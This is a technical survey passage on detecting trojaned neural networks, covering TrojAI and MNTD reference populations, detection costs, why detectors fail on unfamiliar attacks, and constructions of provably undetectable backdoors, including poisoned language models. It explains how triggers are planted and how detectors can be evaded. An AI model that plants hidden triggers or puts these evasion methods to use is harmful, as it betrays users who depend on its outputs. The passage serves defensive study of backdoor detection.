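In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. There is no fixed dataset to poison, so the builder changes what the agent observes, the rewards it gets, or both.

Karra and colleagues trained an agent with a trojan to play the Atari game Boxing. The agent read the state of the game as a list of numbers from 0 to 255. In poisoned games, they added 100 to each number as the trigger, wrapping round at 256, and reversed the sign of every reward. The agent trained on eight clean copies of the game and two poisoned ones in parallel. It then scored an average of 52 across 100 clean test games and −63 across 100 test games with the trigger.

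The TrojAI rounds used simpler worlds that were easier to modify. Reese and colleagues describe four:

- In LavaWorld, the agent crosses a grid to a green square and dies if it steps on lava. The trigger multiplies and shifts the numbers it observes. When the trigger was present during training, the agent got its reward for entering the lava instead.
- In Randomized LavaWorld, lava squares appear at random, and the trigger is a cross of five of them. Such a cross can occur by chance but rarely does, so the builder only has to change the rewards. This is closer to a real attack, since an attacker can seldom alter the signal between a sensor and the network.
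- In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the end. Certain wall colours make it choose the wrong one. The trigger is out of sight by then, so the agent has to remember it.
- In a simulated driving task, a wheeled agent heads for a target and avoids an obstacle while other objects wander about. If those objects flank or follow it in a particular formation, it drives at the obstacle.

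The cybersecurity rounds needed triggers that a real file could contain. In the PDF round, the networks used 135 numerical features, such as the page count and the number of embedded scripts, to classify documents as harmless or malicious. The evaluators chose 3 to 30 of the features that most influenced a clean network and, in some of the harmless documents, set them to values that were especially common or rare in the data. They did not change any labels. The network learned to associate these values with harmless files, so an attacker could disguise malware by giving it the same values. The evaluators kept a poisoned example only if they could turn its features back into a valid PDF.

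Similar rules applied to other file types. Triggers for Android apps could alter only the hardware and permission entries in the app's manifest, the file that declares what an app needs. Triggers in network traffic had to stay out of the packet headers. To make the Android round difficult, the evaluators ran existing detectors on their own trojaned models and found that the best detector was much weaker against one type of attack than against the rest. The choice of attacks therefore partly reflects the weaknesses of detectors at the time.

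### Keeping clean and trojaned models alike

The evaluators took several precautions to keep differences unrelated to trojans from becoming clues for a detector.

NIST required its models to perform well. In the first three rounds every network, clean or trojaned, classified more than 99% of clean images correctly, which left little room for a detector to succeed just by spotting badly trained networks. NIST also had a criterion for attack success rate. The shadow models of Xu and colleagues did not have to meet either standard.

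The second was robustness training. Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, told participants that the organisers were moving on from the second round partly because of concerns about false positives in its data. The third round repeated the second with adversarial training added, in which the builder alters some training images to fool the network but keeps their correct labels. This makes the network harder to fool with small changes. The aim was to leave fewer weaknesses that a detector could mistake for a trojan.

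NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* treats adversarial training as a separate experimental factor. The evaluators used two algorithms, one that alters an image in 2, 4, 8 or 16 small steps and a faster one. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 4, 8 or 16 on a scale of 255, and altered 10% or 30% of the training batches. Researchers could then check whether adversarial training made trojans easier or harder to detect.

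The third was the inert trigger. The evaluators often put the polygon on pictures of classes that it was not meant to affect and kept the correct labels. Without these examples, a network could learn that any picture with a polygon belongs to the target class. The trojan would then act on every sign, and a population meant to contain class-conditional triggers would contain global ones.

Some precautions applied to only one kind of data. In the first round on network traffic, the classifiers could pick up on the hardware and internet addresses in the packet headers, so the evaluators ran a second version of the round a month later with those addresses randomised.

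A software bug in the first round produced models that were labelled as poisoned but had no trigger. In its notice to participants, NIST counted four such models, two in the training set and two in the test set, but its page for the round lists four in the training set and two in the test set. Either count is about half a percent or less of the 1,100 models in those two sets, so the errors can hardly have changed the rankings.

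### The leftover models

The evaluators trained many more networks than they used. Reese and colleagues list 28,235 leftover models from ten rounds, whose weights take up 1,232.3 gigabytes. Together with the 19,264 models in the official datasets, that makes at least 47,499 trained networks.

Some of the leftover models failed the accuracy criterion, and others were surplus from training trojaned networks in bulk. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the public record of the collection, also mentions networks that fell short on attack success rate. Because the leftovers include surplus models, the totals don't give a failure rate. More than half of the leftovers, 15,464, come from the first sentiment-classification round, which used 2,664 models. The fourth image round used 1,583 and left 1,835.

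The collection of rejected models more than doubles the number available for a reference population, with no further training. NIST warns that these networks "should not be considered high quality" and advises users to check the metadata of each one. Using them unchecked could add mislabelled networks, and if trojaned networks failed the accuracy test more often than clean ones, low accuracy would become a clue that a network was trojaned. The rejects could also be useful because they may include attacks that filtering removed from the official sets.

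### Planned levels and random draws

Jumbo sampling randomly determines how many shadow models get each combination of settings. Its 2,048 trojaned models cover common settings well enough, but rare combinations may have few examples or none. TrojAI fixed the levels of its primary factors and drew at random only within each level and for the remaining properties. Its populations are therefore better suited to finding which property of an attack makes detection difficult. Jumbo sampling is simpler and suits a defender who only wants a trained detector.

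The jumbo formula also cannot express some of TrojAI's triggers. Triggers that depend on class, place or colour need examples in which the trigger is present and the label stays correct, and the formula never produces those. It cannot express a sepia filter either, just as it cannot express warping, because the filter computes each new colour value from the pixel's old red, green and blue values together.

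This wider range took a lot of work, because each new kind of trigger required code and a new kind of data usually required new rules about what a valid trigger is. The range is still limited to what the evaluators chose to include. For example, Reese and colleagues discuss attacks that edit the weights directly, but say they made the models for these rounds by data poisoning.

NIST drew the test models of the second and third rounds from the same distribution as the training models. Good results on them therefore showed that a detector could recognise new examples of attacks it had been trained on, as in MNTD's main test. To measure how well a detector recognises an unfamiliar attack, researchers have to leave models with that attack out of its training. Using the metadata, they could train a detector on the second round's polygon models and test it on the filter models, while keeping the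 mix of architectures and the number of classes the same in both groups.

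## How many reference models are needed and what they cost

A reference population costs a lot to build and very little to use. Xu and colleagues timed both parts of MNTD for their digit-reading networks on one NVIDIA RTX 2080, a consumer graphics card from 2018. Each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds, so the preparation took

4,096 × 12 + 125 = 49,277 seconds, or about 13.7 hours.

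This sum excludes the 512 validation models, which would add 1.7 hours. Checking a target model then takes 2.6 milliseconds, because the defender only runs ten queries through it.

### The break-even point

Detection methods that don't use a population start from scratch on each model. If such a method needs s seconds per model, MNTD takes less total time once the defender has checked more than about 49,277 / s models, ignoring the 2.6 milliseconds MNTD needs for each one. The break-even points below use Xu and colleagues' timings of the four methods they compared with MNTD. The last column assumes a population of 128 clean and 128 trojaned models and includes 125 seconds for the meta-classifier.

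| Method | Seconds per model | Models before 4,096 shadow models pay off | Models before 256 pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 27.13 | 1,817 | 118 |
| Spectral Signature | 42.55 | 1,159 | 76 |
| Neural Cleanse | 57.21 | 862 | 56 |
| STRIP | 738.5 | 67 | 5 |

The comparison with Neural Cleanse is the most useful because the other three methods inspect training data or single inputs rather than the model itself.

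All 862 models would have to be digit classifiers, because each task needs its own population of reference models. A company that downloads one digit reader, one speech recogniser and one traffic-sign classifier would be far from the break-even point. The operator of a model marketplace might reach it, and Xu and colleagues mention such an operator as a possible user.

Larger networks don't necessarily move the break-even point. One run of Neural Cleanse takes as long as training about five of the digit shadow models. If both times grew in proportion, the defender would still need to check about 860 models to break even, but training the shadow models before the first check would take much longer.

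The version of MNTD that resists adaptive attackers requires the defender to tune the queries again for each new random meta-classifier. If that takes the same 125 seconds and the defender does it for every target model, each check takes longer than Neural Cleanse, so the defender never recovers the time spent training the reference models. Xu and colleagues suggest using one random meta-classifier for a batch of models, which reduces the tuning time to about a second per model for a batch of 100.

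### How few models are enough

Xu and colleagues varied the number of shadow models for patch triggers in MNIST and CIFAR-10. They describe detection as good with 128 clean and 128 trojaned models, and the AUC kept rising as they added more. The 256-model population takes less than an hour to prepare.

The targets' triggers came from the same ranges as the shadow models', so the curve shows how many shadow models a meta-classifier needs to learn a known range of attacks. Adding more models from that range may do little to help it detect attacks outside the range.

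Xu and colleagues used fewer models when the networks were larger. For a test on photographs of cats and dogs with six standard architectures, they trained only 32 clean and 32 trojaned shadow models per architecture to save time, and expected that more would improve detection. (They give the total for five architectures as 640, but five sets of 64 make 320.)

A much smaller population can work in an easy case. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment with 400 small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothes. The networks had three or five layers, and the trigger was a checkerboard or a watermark. A linear classifier on each network's sorted weights reached an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training models. That population had two triggers and two architectures, while jumbo sampling covers thousands of settings, so neither 20 nor 4,096 is the number of models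 needed in general.

### What larger networks would cost

The digit network in MNTD has about 281,000 parameters, going by the layer sizes Xu and colleagues list. Language models in TrojAI have up to 9 billion, about 32,000 times as many.

More recent work gives training times for networks between these extremes and for language models. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ArcGen*, built a detector meant to work across image-classifier architectures. They put training at 15 minutes per model and used 256 models for each of three architectures, doubled (presumably once clean and once trojaned), for a total of 1,536 models and 384 GPU-hours, or 48 hours on eight graphics cards. The GPU time is 28 times the MNTD figure for fewer than half as many models, partly because their networks are properly trained. Their clean ResNet18 classifies 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 39% for MNTD's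 clean shadow models.

The full evaluation used 16,896 models. If each took 15 minutes, they would take 4,224 GPU-hours in total, mostly to measure how well the detectors work.

For language models, *Pick Your Poison* (2026) gives the time for one fine-tuning run and its evaluation on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre card. The paper studies how an attacker can choose better poisoned examples, so its runs do not form a reference population for a detector, but a defender who plants trojans by fine-tuning would do similar work. The table shows the published times multiplied by each of two population sizes. The rows are only roughly comparable because the cards differ in speed.

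| Network | Time per model | 256 models | 4,096 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD digit reader | 12 seconds | 0.9 hours | 14 hours |
| *ArcGen* image classifier | 15 minutes | 64 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Qwen3-4B, writing code | 5–7 minutes | 21–30 hours | 341–478 hours |
| Qwen3-4B, online shopping task | 36 minutes | 154 hours | 2,458 hours |
| LLaMA, without measuring attack success | 40 minutes | 171 hours | 2,731 hours |
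| LLaMA, with attack success measured | 3 hours | 768 hours | 12,288 hours |

The last two rows show that checking a trojan can take longer than planting it. Measuring attack success requires the model to generate text for many prompts, which raises the time per model from 40 minutes to about 3 hours. A careful builder would measure it for the trojaned half only:

2,048 × 3 hours + 2,048 × 40 minutes ≈ 7,500 GPU-hours.

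*Pick Your Poison* puts the cost of 76 GPU-hours at $75–150, or about $1–2 per hour. At that rate, this population would cost roughly $7,500–15,000. A population with 128 models of each kind would take about 470 GPU-hours and cost less than $1,000. A government laboratory or a large company can afford either, but has to pay again for every base model it wants to cover.

The calculations also assume that every trojan is successfully implanted. Karra and colleagues got 6 usable models out of 45 from one of their MNIST configurations, and at that rate each usable model requires 7.5 training runs on average.

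Storage is also a problem. The models in TrojAI's first language model set, from April 2024, average 12.7 gigabytes each. At that size, 256 models would need about as much space as all 19,264 TrojAI networks together, and 4,096 would need 52,000 gigabytes. Query tuning makes this worse because each pass runs the queries through every shadow model and computes gradients. Reading the 52,000 gigabytes once, at 5 gigabytes per second, would take almost three hours. Small adapters on one shared model avoid most of this.

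All the language-model figures are for fine-tuning. Training 256 models separately from random starting weights would cost a defender 256 times what the developer paid for one. Reese and colleagues say that the TrojAI evaluators trained from scratch where they could, because it gave more varied weights, but that this took too much computation even for their smaller language models.

### TrojAI released fewer and fewer models

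TrojAI gave its teams 1,000 or more training models per round in 2020, but 11 or 12 in the language-model detection rounds of 2024. This table shows selected rounds from Reese and colleagues' list, with average model sizes calculated from their totals.

| Round | Kind of network | Released for training | Withheld for testing | Megabytes per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 1,000 | 200 | 103 |
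| August 2020 | Image classifiers | 1,104 | 288 | 160 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment classifiers | 1,656 | 1,008 | 13 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment classifiers | 48 | 960 | 19 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 720 | 325 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 288 | 432 | 145 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 121 | 365 | 295 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 120 | 240 | 572 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | 12,694 |
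| October 2024 | Large language models | 11 | 136 | 2,161 |

Reese and colleagues say that the evaluators shrank the training sets on purpose, to push teams towards more general detectors and to imitate a defender who has little to learn from. They add that in some cases teams received one clean and one poisoned model. But the only training set of two in their list belongs to a round on removing trojans, and the smallest detection set has 11 models.

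The numbers mostly support the stated reason. The number of released models fell most sharply between March and April 2021, from 1,656 to 48, and the networks in both rounds were tiny. For the April round, the evaluators trained 960 models for testing and had another 2,106 left over, so they could easily have released more than 48. The same is true of October 2024, when they had 136 language models for testing and released 11.

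Cost probably mattered in April 2024, when the whole official set had only 24 models. A trojaned model could have several triggers, and it qualified only if each one worked more than 95% of the time. A separate analysis in the same report started from 40 more models that NIST had trained for this round but left out of the official set.

The policy also meant that a team relying on a large reference population had to build one itself or find another method, so the later rounds favoured detectors that look for a trigger in each model separately.

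### Many features, few models

A trained detector needs more examples as its number of features grows. MNTD's meta-classifier learns from 4,096 models and receives 100 numbers per model, regardless of the model's size, although query tuning adds 7,840 adjustable pixel values on MNIST. The number of weight statistics grows with the network. Ten statistics for each of 50 layers make 500 features, or 100,000 if each layer has 200 channels and the detector treats the channels separately.

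Suppose the population has 6 clean and 6 trojaned models, about what TrojAI's teams received in April 2024. A feature unrelated to trojans ranks these 12 models in random order. The 6 trojaned models can fall in 924 different sets of places, and in two of these, all at the top or all at the bottom, the feature separates the two groups perfectly. The chance of this is 2/924, or about 1 in 460, so about two of every 1,000 unrelated features will look like perfect detectors, as would about 19 million of 9 billion individual weights.

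Combining features makes the problem worse, because with 11 or more features a linear classifier can normally split 12 models into any two groups, even randomly assigned ones. A perfect score on the training models is then no evidence that the classifier will label a new model correctly.

With 60 models of each kind, a useless feature has almost no chance of separating the groups perfectly. But if a builder searches a million useless weights and keeps the 1,000 that best separate the training models, each will have an AUC of about 0.67 or higher on those models (or 0.33 or lower, which is just as usable with the sign reversed).

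Reese and colleagues describe how one TrojAI team chose which raw weights to train its linear classifiers on. The team scored each weight tensor (a block of weights such as one layer's matrix) by the average AUC of a small classifier on validation splits, and kept the best 25 tensors. From those tensors, the team then kept the 1,000 weights that best separated the classes. The validation splits help to weed out tensors that only score well by chance, as long as there are enough models to split. With 12 models, a split that holds out four leaves eight to train on.

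More features also take longer to compute. Another team's weight-statistics detector took 9 to 50 minutes in total for each of six rounds, but 34 hours for the February 2023 object detectors, from which it extracted many more features, including the singular values of many weight tensors.

That team also found that, with the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, detection became less accurate as the networks grew. Reese and colleagues offer two explanations. A large network may have more room to spread a trojan over many small changes in its weights, or the detector may have too few training models for the extra features. They also warn that different architectures are not strictly comparable. If the shortage of training models is to blame, a larger population would restore the accuracy at a predictable cost. If the trojan is harder to see in the weights of a large network, the same spending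 may improve accuracy very little. Growing the population along with the networks would help to tell these explanations apart, but this is expensive for large models.

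## Why a detector can fail on models unlike its reference population

A larger population helps a detector recognise the attacks its builder sampled, but the detector can still fail on other models for several reasons. An unseen trojan may affect the detector's features differently from the trojans in the population. Clean models from a new dataset or architecture may also look different from the clean models in the population. Or the detector may have learned an accidental difference between its clean and trojaned training examples. A poor test result does not show which of these happened, and each needs a different remedy.

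### One score, four situations

Suppose a detector gives each model a single score. Clean models' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of trojaned models from the reference population follow N(3,1). The AUC is the chance that a random trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one. The difference between their scores has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal value falls below z. The defender sets the cut-off at 1.5, halfway between the two means.

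| Models under inspection | Clean scores | Trojaned scores | AUC | Trojaned models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the population | N(0,1) | N(3,1) | 0.98 | 93% | 7% |
| Unseen trojan | N(0,1) | N(0.5,1) | 0.64 | 16% | 7% |
| New architecture, all scores up by 2 | N(2,1) | N(5,1) | 0.98 | nearly 100% | 69% |
| New architecture, all scores down by 2 | N(−2,1) | N(1,1) | 0.98 | 31% | 0.02% |

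In the second row, the unseen trojan barely changes the features the detector uses, so moving the cut-off hardly helps. At 0.25, the best cut-off if half the models are trojaned, the detector catches 60% of trojaned models and flags 40% of clean ones. The defender needs new features, or examples of the new trojan from which the meta-classifier can learn a better way to combine the existing features.

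The last two rows have the opposite problem. The detector still separates clean from trojaned models as well as before, so the AUC stays at 0.98, but the old cut-off no longer works. In one case it flags most clean models, and in the other it misses most trojaned ones. A defender can set a new cut-off by scoring some clean models of the new architecture, and needs no trojaned models if both groups have shifted by the same amount. If only the clean scores rise by 2 and the trojaned ones stay at 3, the AUC falls to 0.76.

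The AUC reported on a new architecture is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a user would get. AUC can reveal the shift if the test mixes architectures. With equal numbers of old and new models in the third row's situation, the AUC over the whole batch is 0.93. False alarms are also easy to overlook because almost all defences report results only on backdoored models and give no false-positive rate for clean ones, as Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observed in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*.

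### Accidental differences

Suppose the trojan accounts for only 1 of the 3 points between the population's clean and trojaned scores. The other 2 come from an incidental difference between the two groups, such as the number of training updates. The detector still has an AUC of 0.98 on new models that the builder makes in the same way, so testing on held-out models from this population does not expose the problem.

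Trojaned models that lack the accidental difference have scores drawn from N(1,1), which gives an AUC of 0.76 against ordinary clean models. If the clean models under inspection happen to have the difference, their scores come from N(2,1) and the AUC falls to 0.24, which is worse than guessing.

MNTD's trojaned shadow models get more training updates than its clean ones. There is no evidence that the detector relies on this difference, but its main test could not have shown whether it does, because Xu and colleagues made the trojaned target models in the same way. TrojAI's accuracy requirement applies to both clean and trojaned models, which guards against a detector telling them apart by accuracy. A defender can look for other such clues by testing the detector on trojans planted by another method or on models from another builder.

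### What the tuned queries respond to

The small local patterns in MNTD's tuned MNIST queries are one hint of how a population shapes the detector's features. Xu and colleagues tentatively, and plausibly, attribute these patterns to the small local triggers in most of the trojaned shadow models. A query with patch-like spots probably activates some of these trojans a little, which changes the network's outputs. The same query might have no effect on a trojan that responds to a picture's overall colour. If all 100 outputs match a clean network's, no meta-classifier can detect the trojan from them.

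The results on blended triggers count somewhat against this worry, since MNTD detected them almost perfectly on MNIST despite the local queries. If Xu and colleagues' explanation is right, the local patterns should disappear when the queries are tuned on a population with only whole-image triggers.

### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that people train on one kind of data and use on another, such as a spam filter that a new user takes over from a group of earlier users. For a trojan detector, each example is a model's feature vector. The source S is the reference population, and the target T is the collection of models that the defender will inspect. If the defender chooses a classifier h from a class H, then with probability at least 1 − δ

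ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S,T) + 4·√((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

The terms are:

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the probabilities that h misclassifies a model from the source and from the target.
- d(S,T) measures how different the two collections look to classifiers in H. Any two classifiers disagree on some share of the source models and some share of the target models. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between those shares for any pair in H. It needs no labels, and the defender estimates it from m models of each collection.
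- The square-root term allows for error in that estimate. Here v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are.
- λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach.

The proof assumes that the models in each sample are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that v is finite. It makes no assumption about how S and T are related, so λ has to appear in the bound.

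If unseen trojans look like clean models, no classifier in H does well on both the reference population and the target models, so λ is large. Even when λ is small, a detector can fail because it relies on an accidental difference between the clean and trojaned models in the reference population. A classifier that uses this difference and one that uses the trojan itself may agree on nearly every reference model but disagree on many target models, which makes d large.

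The bound is easy to compute for the single-score example if H contains every possible cut-off, half the models in each collection are trojaned, and we ignore the square-root term, as if m were unlimited.

| Target models | ε_S | ½·d | λ | Bound on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen trojan | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| All scores up by 2 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

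Both bounds are correct but useless, since flipping a coin gives an error of 0.5. A large bound means only that the theorem cannot rule out failure, not that the detector will fail.

With realistic numbers of models, the square-root term loosens the bound further. A linear classifier on MNTD's 100 outputs has a VC dimension of 101. Even with 4,096 models from each collection, this term alone would be 2.7 at δ = 0.05, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about five million from each. Ben-David and colleagues said their own datasets were much too small for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

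They used the theory as a qualitative guide instead. They trained classifiers to judge product reviews and tested them on clothing reviews. They also trained a linear classifier to tell clothing reviews from reviews of each of the other product types. Classifiers trained on product types that were easier to tell from clothing had higher error rates on the clothing reviews.

A defender could do the same by training a classifier to distinguish the population from a batch of incoming models. However, half the population is trojaned, whereas few downloaded models are. In the single-score example, a batch with 1% trojaned models of the familiar kind gives ½·d = 0.42, even though nothing about the models is new. Comparing the batch with only the clean half of the population mostly avoids this problem. This check can detect a new architecture or dataset, but it would probably miss a few unfamiliar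 trojans in a large batch.

The defender cannot estimate λ without labelled trojaned models from the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would not need the source data.

### No detector for every attack

Pichler and colleagues proved that no detector can work against all possible attacks. In their setting, the training examples come either from a clean distribution P₀ or from a mixture of P₀ and a backdoor distribution P_b. The detector is given the trained network and some extra clean data, and has to guess which of the two the training examples came from.

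The proof covers even a stronger detector that has the training data and knows P₀ exactly. The detector must succeed for every pair P₀ and P_b that differ by at least a set amount. When there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee an error below ½ unless that amount is so large that the two distributions cannot overlap.

If the number of possible examples is finite, the detector needs a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of that number. A greyscale image of 28×28 pixels has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values. By this scaling, the required number of images would have more than 900 digits, whereas MNIST has 60,000 training images.

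This is a worst-case result, in which both the clean data and the attack may be the hardest ones for the detector. The definition also counts any sufficiently different data as a backdoor, even if the network does not learn to misbehave. Real attacks have to make the network misbehave, which may leave more of a trace.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must assume something about the attacker, explicitly or implicitly, and note that detection can still succeed in specific settings. Choosing a reference population is one way of making such an assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict MNTD's good results on attacks from the family it sampled. It also doesn't identify which attacks outside that family MNTD would miss.

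### Trojans that more examples would not expose

The usual remedy for an unfamiliar attack is to add examples of it to the population. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents trojans for which this remedy fails. It calls a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from normally trained ones with more than a negligible advantage. Its two main constructions differ in what the defender is allowed to see.

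The first method works on any classifier and hides the trojan from a defender who can only query the network. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the network returns the answer that the attacker encoded in the input. Otherwise it returns the original network's answer.

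Goldwasser and colleagues' proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures, a standard assumption in cryptography. A detector like MNTD would get the same outputs from the backdoored network as from the original, and so would give both the same score. Adding such networks to the population would not help, because every attacker can use a new key. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check inside the network, so someone who can inspect the weights and structure might find it.

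The second construction hides the trojan even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains only the output layer of a network with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker trains the network honestly but draws the hidden weights from a special distribution, so that they look like ordinary random numbers but contain a secret direction. Adding a small secret vector to any input reverses the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the network's answer.

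Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this backdoor is undetectable if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. They also constructed a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, which is undetectable under a different hardness assumption.

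The second result applies even if the defender knows the attack and trains thousands of models with the same kind of trojan as the models under inspection. Building the population, fitting a meta-classifier and scoring a model together make up an efficient algorithm, so the detector's AUC can exceed 0.5 by only a negligible amount.

The result does not show that ordinary trojans are undetectable. Most networks in use have trained hidden layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. They call the construction a proof of concept. They suggest that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing methods find statistical traces of poisoning. Poisoned models may well contain traces that a detector can learn, but the theory does not establish whether different poisoning attacks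 leave similar traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on what poisoning can hide when the trigger rule (the rule that decides which inputs set off the trojan) affects training only through the labels of the poisoned data. The attacker's training procedure must then learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. An attacker using this kind of poisoning also cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

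Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

Kaneko's proof is little help to someone checking a downloaded model, because it assumes the defender has inputs labelled by whether they set off the trojan, which that person normally lacks. His results also cover only reconstructing the trigger rule, which he notes is a different problem from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

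## Controlled tests on unseen triggers and insertion methods

The theory doesn't establish how well a detector trained on ordinary poisoning attacks recognises other realistic attacks, so this has to be tested on attacks held out of training. Xu and colleagues ran several such tests on MNTD in 2019 and 2020. Other groups have since tested triggers that differ more from those in the reference population.

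### MNTD on attacks outside its distribution

For most of these tests, Xu and colleagues reused the 4,096 shadow models from their main experiment. For each new attack, they trained 256 trojaned target models and checked that the trojan worked. The attacks differed from the population in one of three respects:

- Shape. Five new masks (an apple, corners, a diagonal, a heart and a watermark) had random pixel values in each model. A sixth trigger changed a single pixel in each corner.
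- Goal. The attack was all-to-all, whereas every trojan in the population had a single target label.
- Insertion method. The parameter attack adds a trojan to a finished network without access to its training data. The latent attack plants a trojan that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the network.

The table compares each AUC with the score on small solid patches, the closest match among the attacks that the population covered.

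| Attack on the target models | MNIST | Change | CIFAR-10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (covered) | 0.9977 | | 0.9195 | |
| Apple | 0.9673 | −0.030 | 0.8938 | −0.026 |
| Corners | 0.9874 | −0.010 | 0.9309 | +0.011 |
| Diagonal | 0.9980 | 0.000 | 0.9757 | +0.056 |
| Heart | 0.9901 | −0.008 | 0.9382 | +0.019 |
| Watermark | 0.9993 | +0.002 | 0.9732 | +0.054 |
| One pixel in each corner | 1.0000 | +0.002 | 0.9697 | +0.050 |
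| All-to-all | 0.9995 | +0.002 | 0.9862 | +0.067 |
| Parameter attack | 0.9999 | +0.002 | 0.9887 | +0.069 |
| Latent attack | 0.9907 | −0.007 | 0.9278 | +0.008 |

Only the apple did clearly worse than the covered patches. Its drop on MNIST is about four times the standard error expected with 256 models of each kind. The similar drop on CIFAR-10 could be chance, because the scores there are less precise.

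The largest drop came on spoken commands, where Xu and colleagues used a trigger in three separate stretches of the recording and the AUC fell from 0.9990 to 0.9321. By their description, the stretches last 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 seconds, which fills the whole one-second recording. If that is accurate, the trigger replaced the entire input, which the jumbo distribution never does, since its input-sized triggers are always faint. With separated triggers, the AUC rose on the electricity records (from 0.9810 to 1.0000) and the film reviews (from 0.8923 to 0.9432).

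On CIFAR-10, the detector scored higher on eight of the nine unseen attacks than on the covered one. Training is unlikely to prepare a detector better for unfamiliar trojans than for familiar ones, so these attacks were probably easier to detect in the first place. The covered patches could be as small as 2×2 pixels, while the five new shapes change many more pixels. All-to-all trojans also seem to disturb a network more. The version of MNTD trained only on clean models had an AUC of 0.62 on MNIST patches but 0.97 on all-to-all attacks.

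The comparison therefore mixes how unfamiliar an attack is with how conspicuous it is. A third score, the AUC of a detector trained on the new attack itself, would separate the two. If that detector reached, say, 0.999 on all-to-all attacks in CIFAR-10, MNTD's 0.986 would include a small loss from unfamiliarity, even though it is well above the 0.92 for patches.

### How unforeseen the attacks were

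Xu and colleagues call these attacks unforeseen. Their random sampling could not have produced any of them, but most closely resemble attacks it could have produced.

The new shapes all fit the sampling formula, and only the procedure for drawing masks excluded them. Xu and colleagues stress that the shapes change many pixels, while the patches in the population change at most 25. But about a fifth of the trojaned shadow models had a trigger covering the whole image, so the new shapes fall between the patches and the whole-image triggers in size.

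The all-to-all attack doesn't fit the formula, but on MNIST its trigger was four pixels in a corner, about the size of the smallest patches in the population. The test therefore shows that MNTD can recognise a new attack goal when the trigger is familiar. This may be because the target labels in the population were spread evenly over the classes, so the meta-classifier could not rely on one particular label becoming more likely and had to learn signs of a trojan that apply to any label.

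The parameter attack sounds like a different way of making a trojan, but it ends in a form of poisoning:

1. The attacker chooses the trigger's shape and place, and an optimisation procedure finds pixel values to suit the network.
2. The attacker reconstructs inputs from the network to replace the missing training data.
3. The attacker adds the trigger to the reconstructed inputs and retrains the network to respond with the malicious label.

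The trigger was a 4×4 patch on MNIST, within the range of sizes in the population, and an 8×8 patch on CIFAR-10, larger than any sampled patch. The test covers an attack that starts from a trained network and optimises the trigger for it, but not one that writes a trojan into the weights without retraining, such as the signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues. The retraining may also have made detection easier, because if the clean target models had no similar round of retraining, the meta-classifier could have picked up its effects instead of the trojan's.

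The latent attack is the most independent test because it was published after Xu and colleagues first proposed MNTD, and they did not change MNTD to target it. The attacker guesses the user's task and includes it in training, plants the trojan, and then removes the traces of that task.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned both the shadow models and the target models before running MNTD, so the trojans were already active. By then they were probably much like ordinary patch trojans. Neural Cleanse, which assumes a small trigger and one target label, also detected them fairly well, with AUCs of 0.95 on MNIST and 0.84 on CIFAR-10. A user therefore can't tell from these results whether MNTD would find the dormant trojan in the model as downloaded. The user could fine-tune the model and check it before relying on it, but would need shadow models fine-tuned the same way.

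### Triggers that a fixed pattern cannot produce

Other attacks differ more fundamentally from the population because the change they make depends on the image. WaNet, for example, warps the image, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. If BppAttack kept every eighth of 256 levels, pixel values of 197 and 203 would both become 200, so one pixel would get brighter and the other darker. No fixed pattern has this effect. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) also describes input-aware attacks, which adapt the trigger to each input, and attacks that use a change in the image's colour distribution as the trigger.

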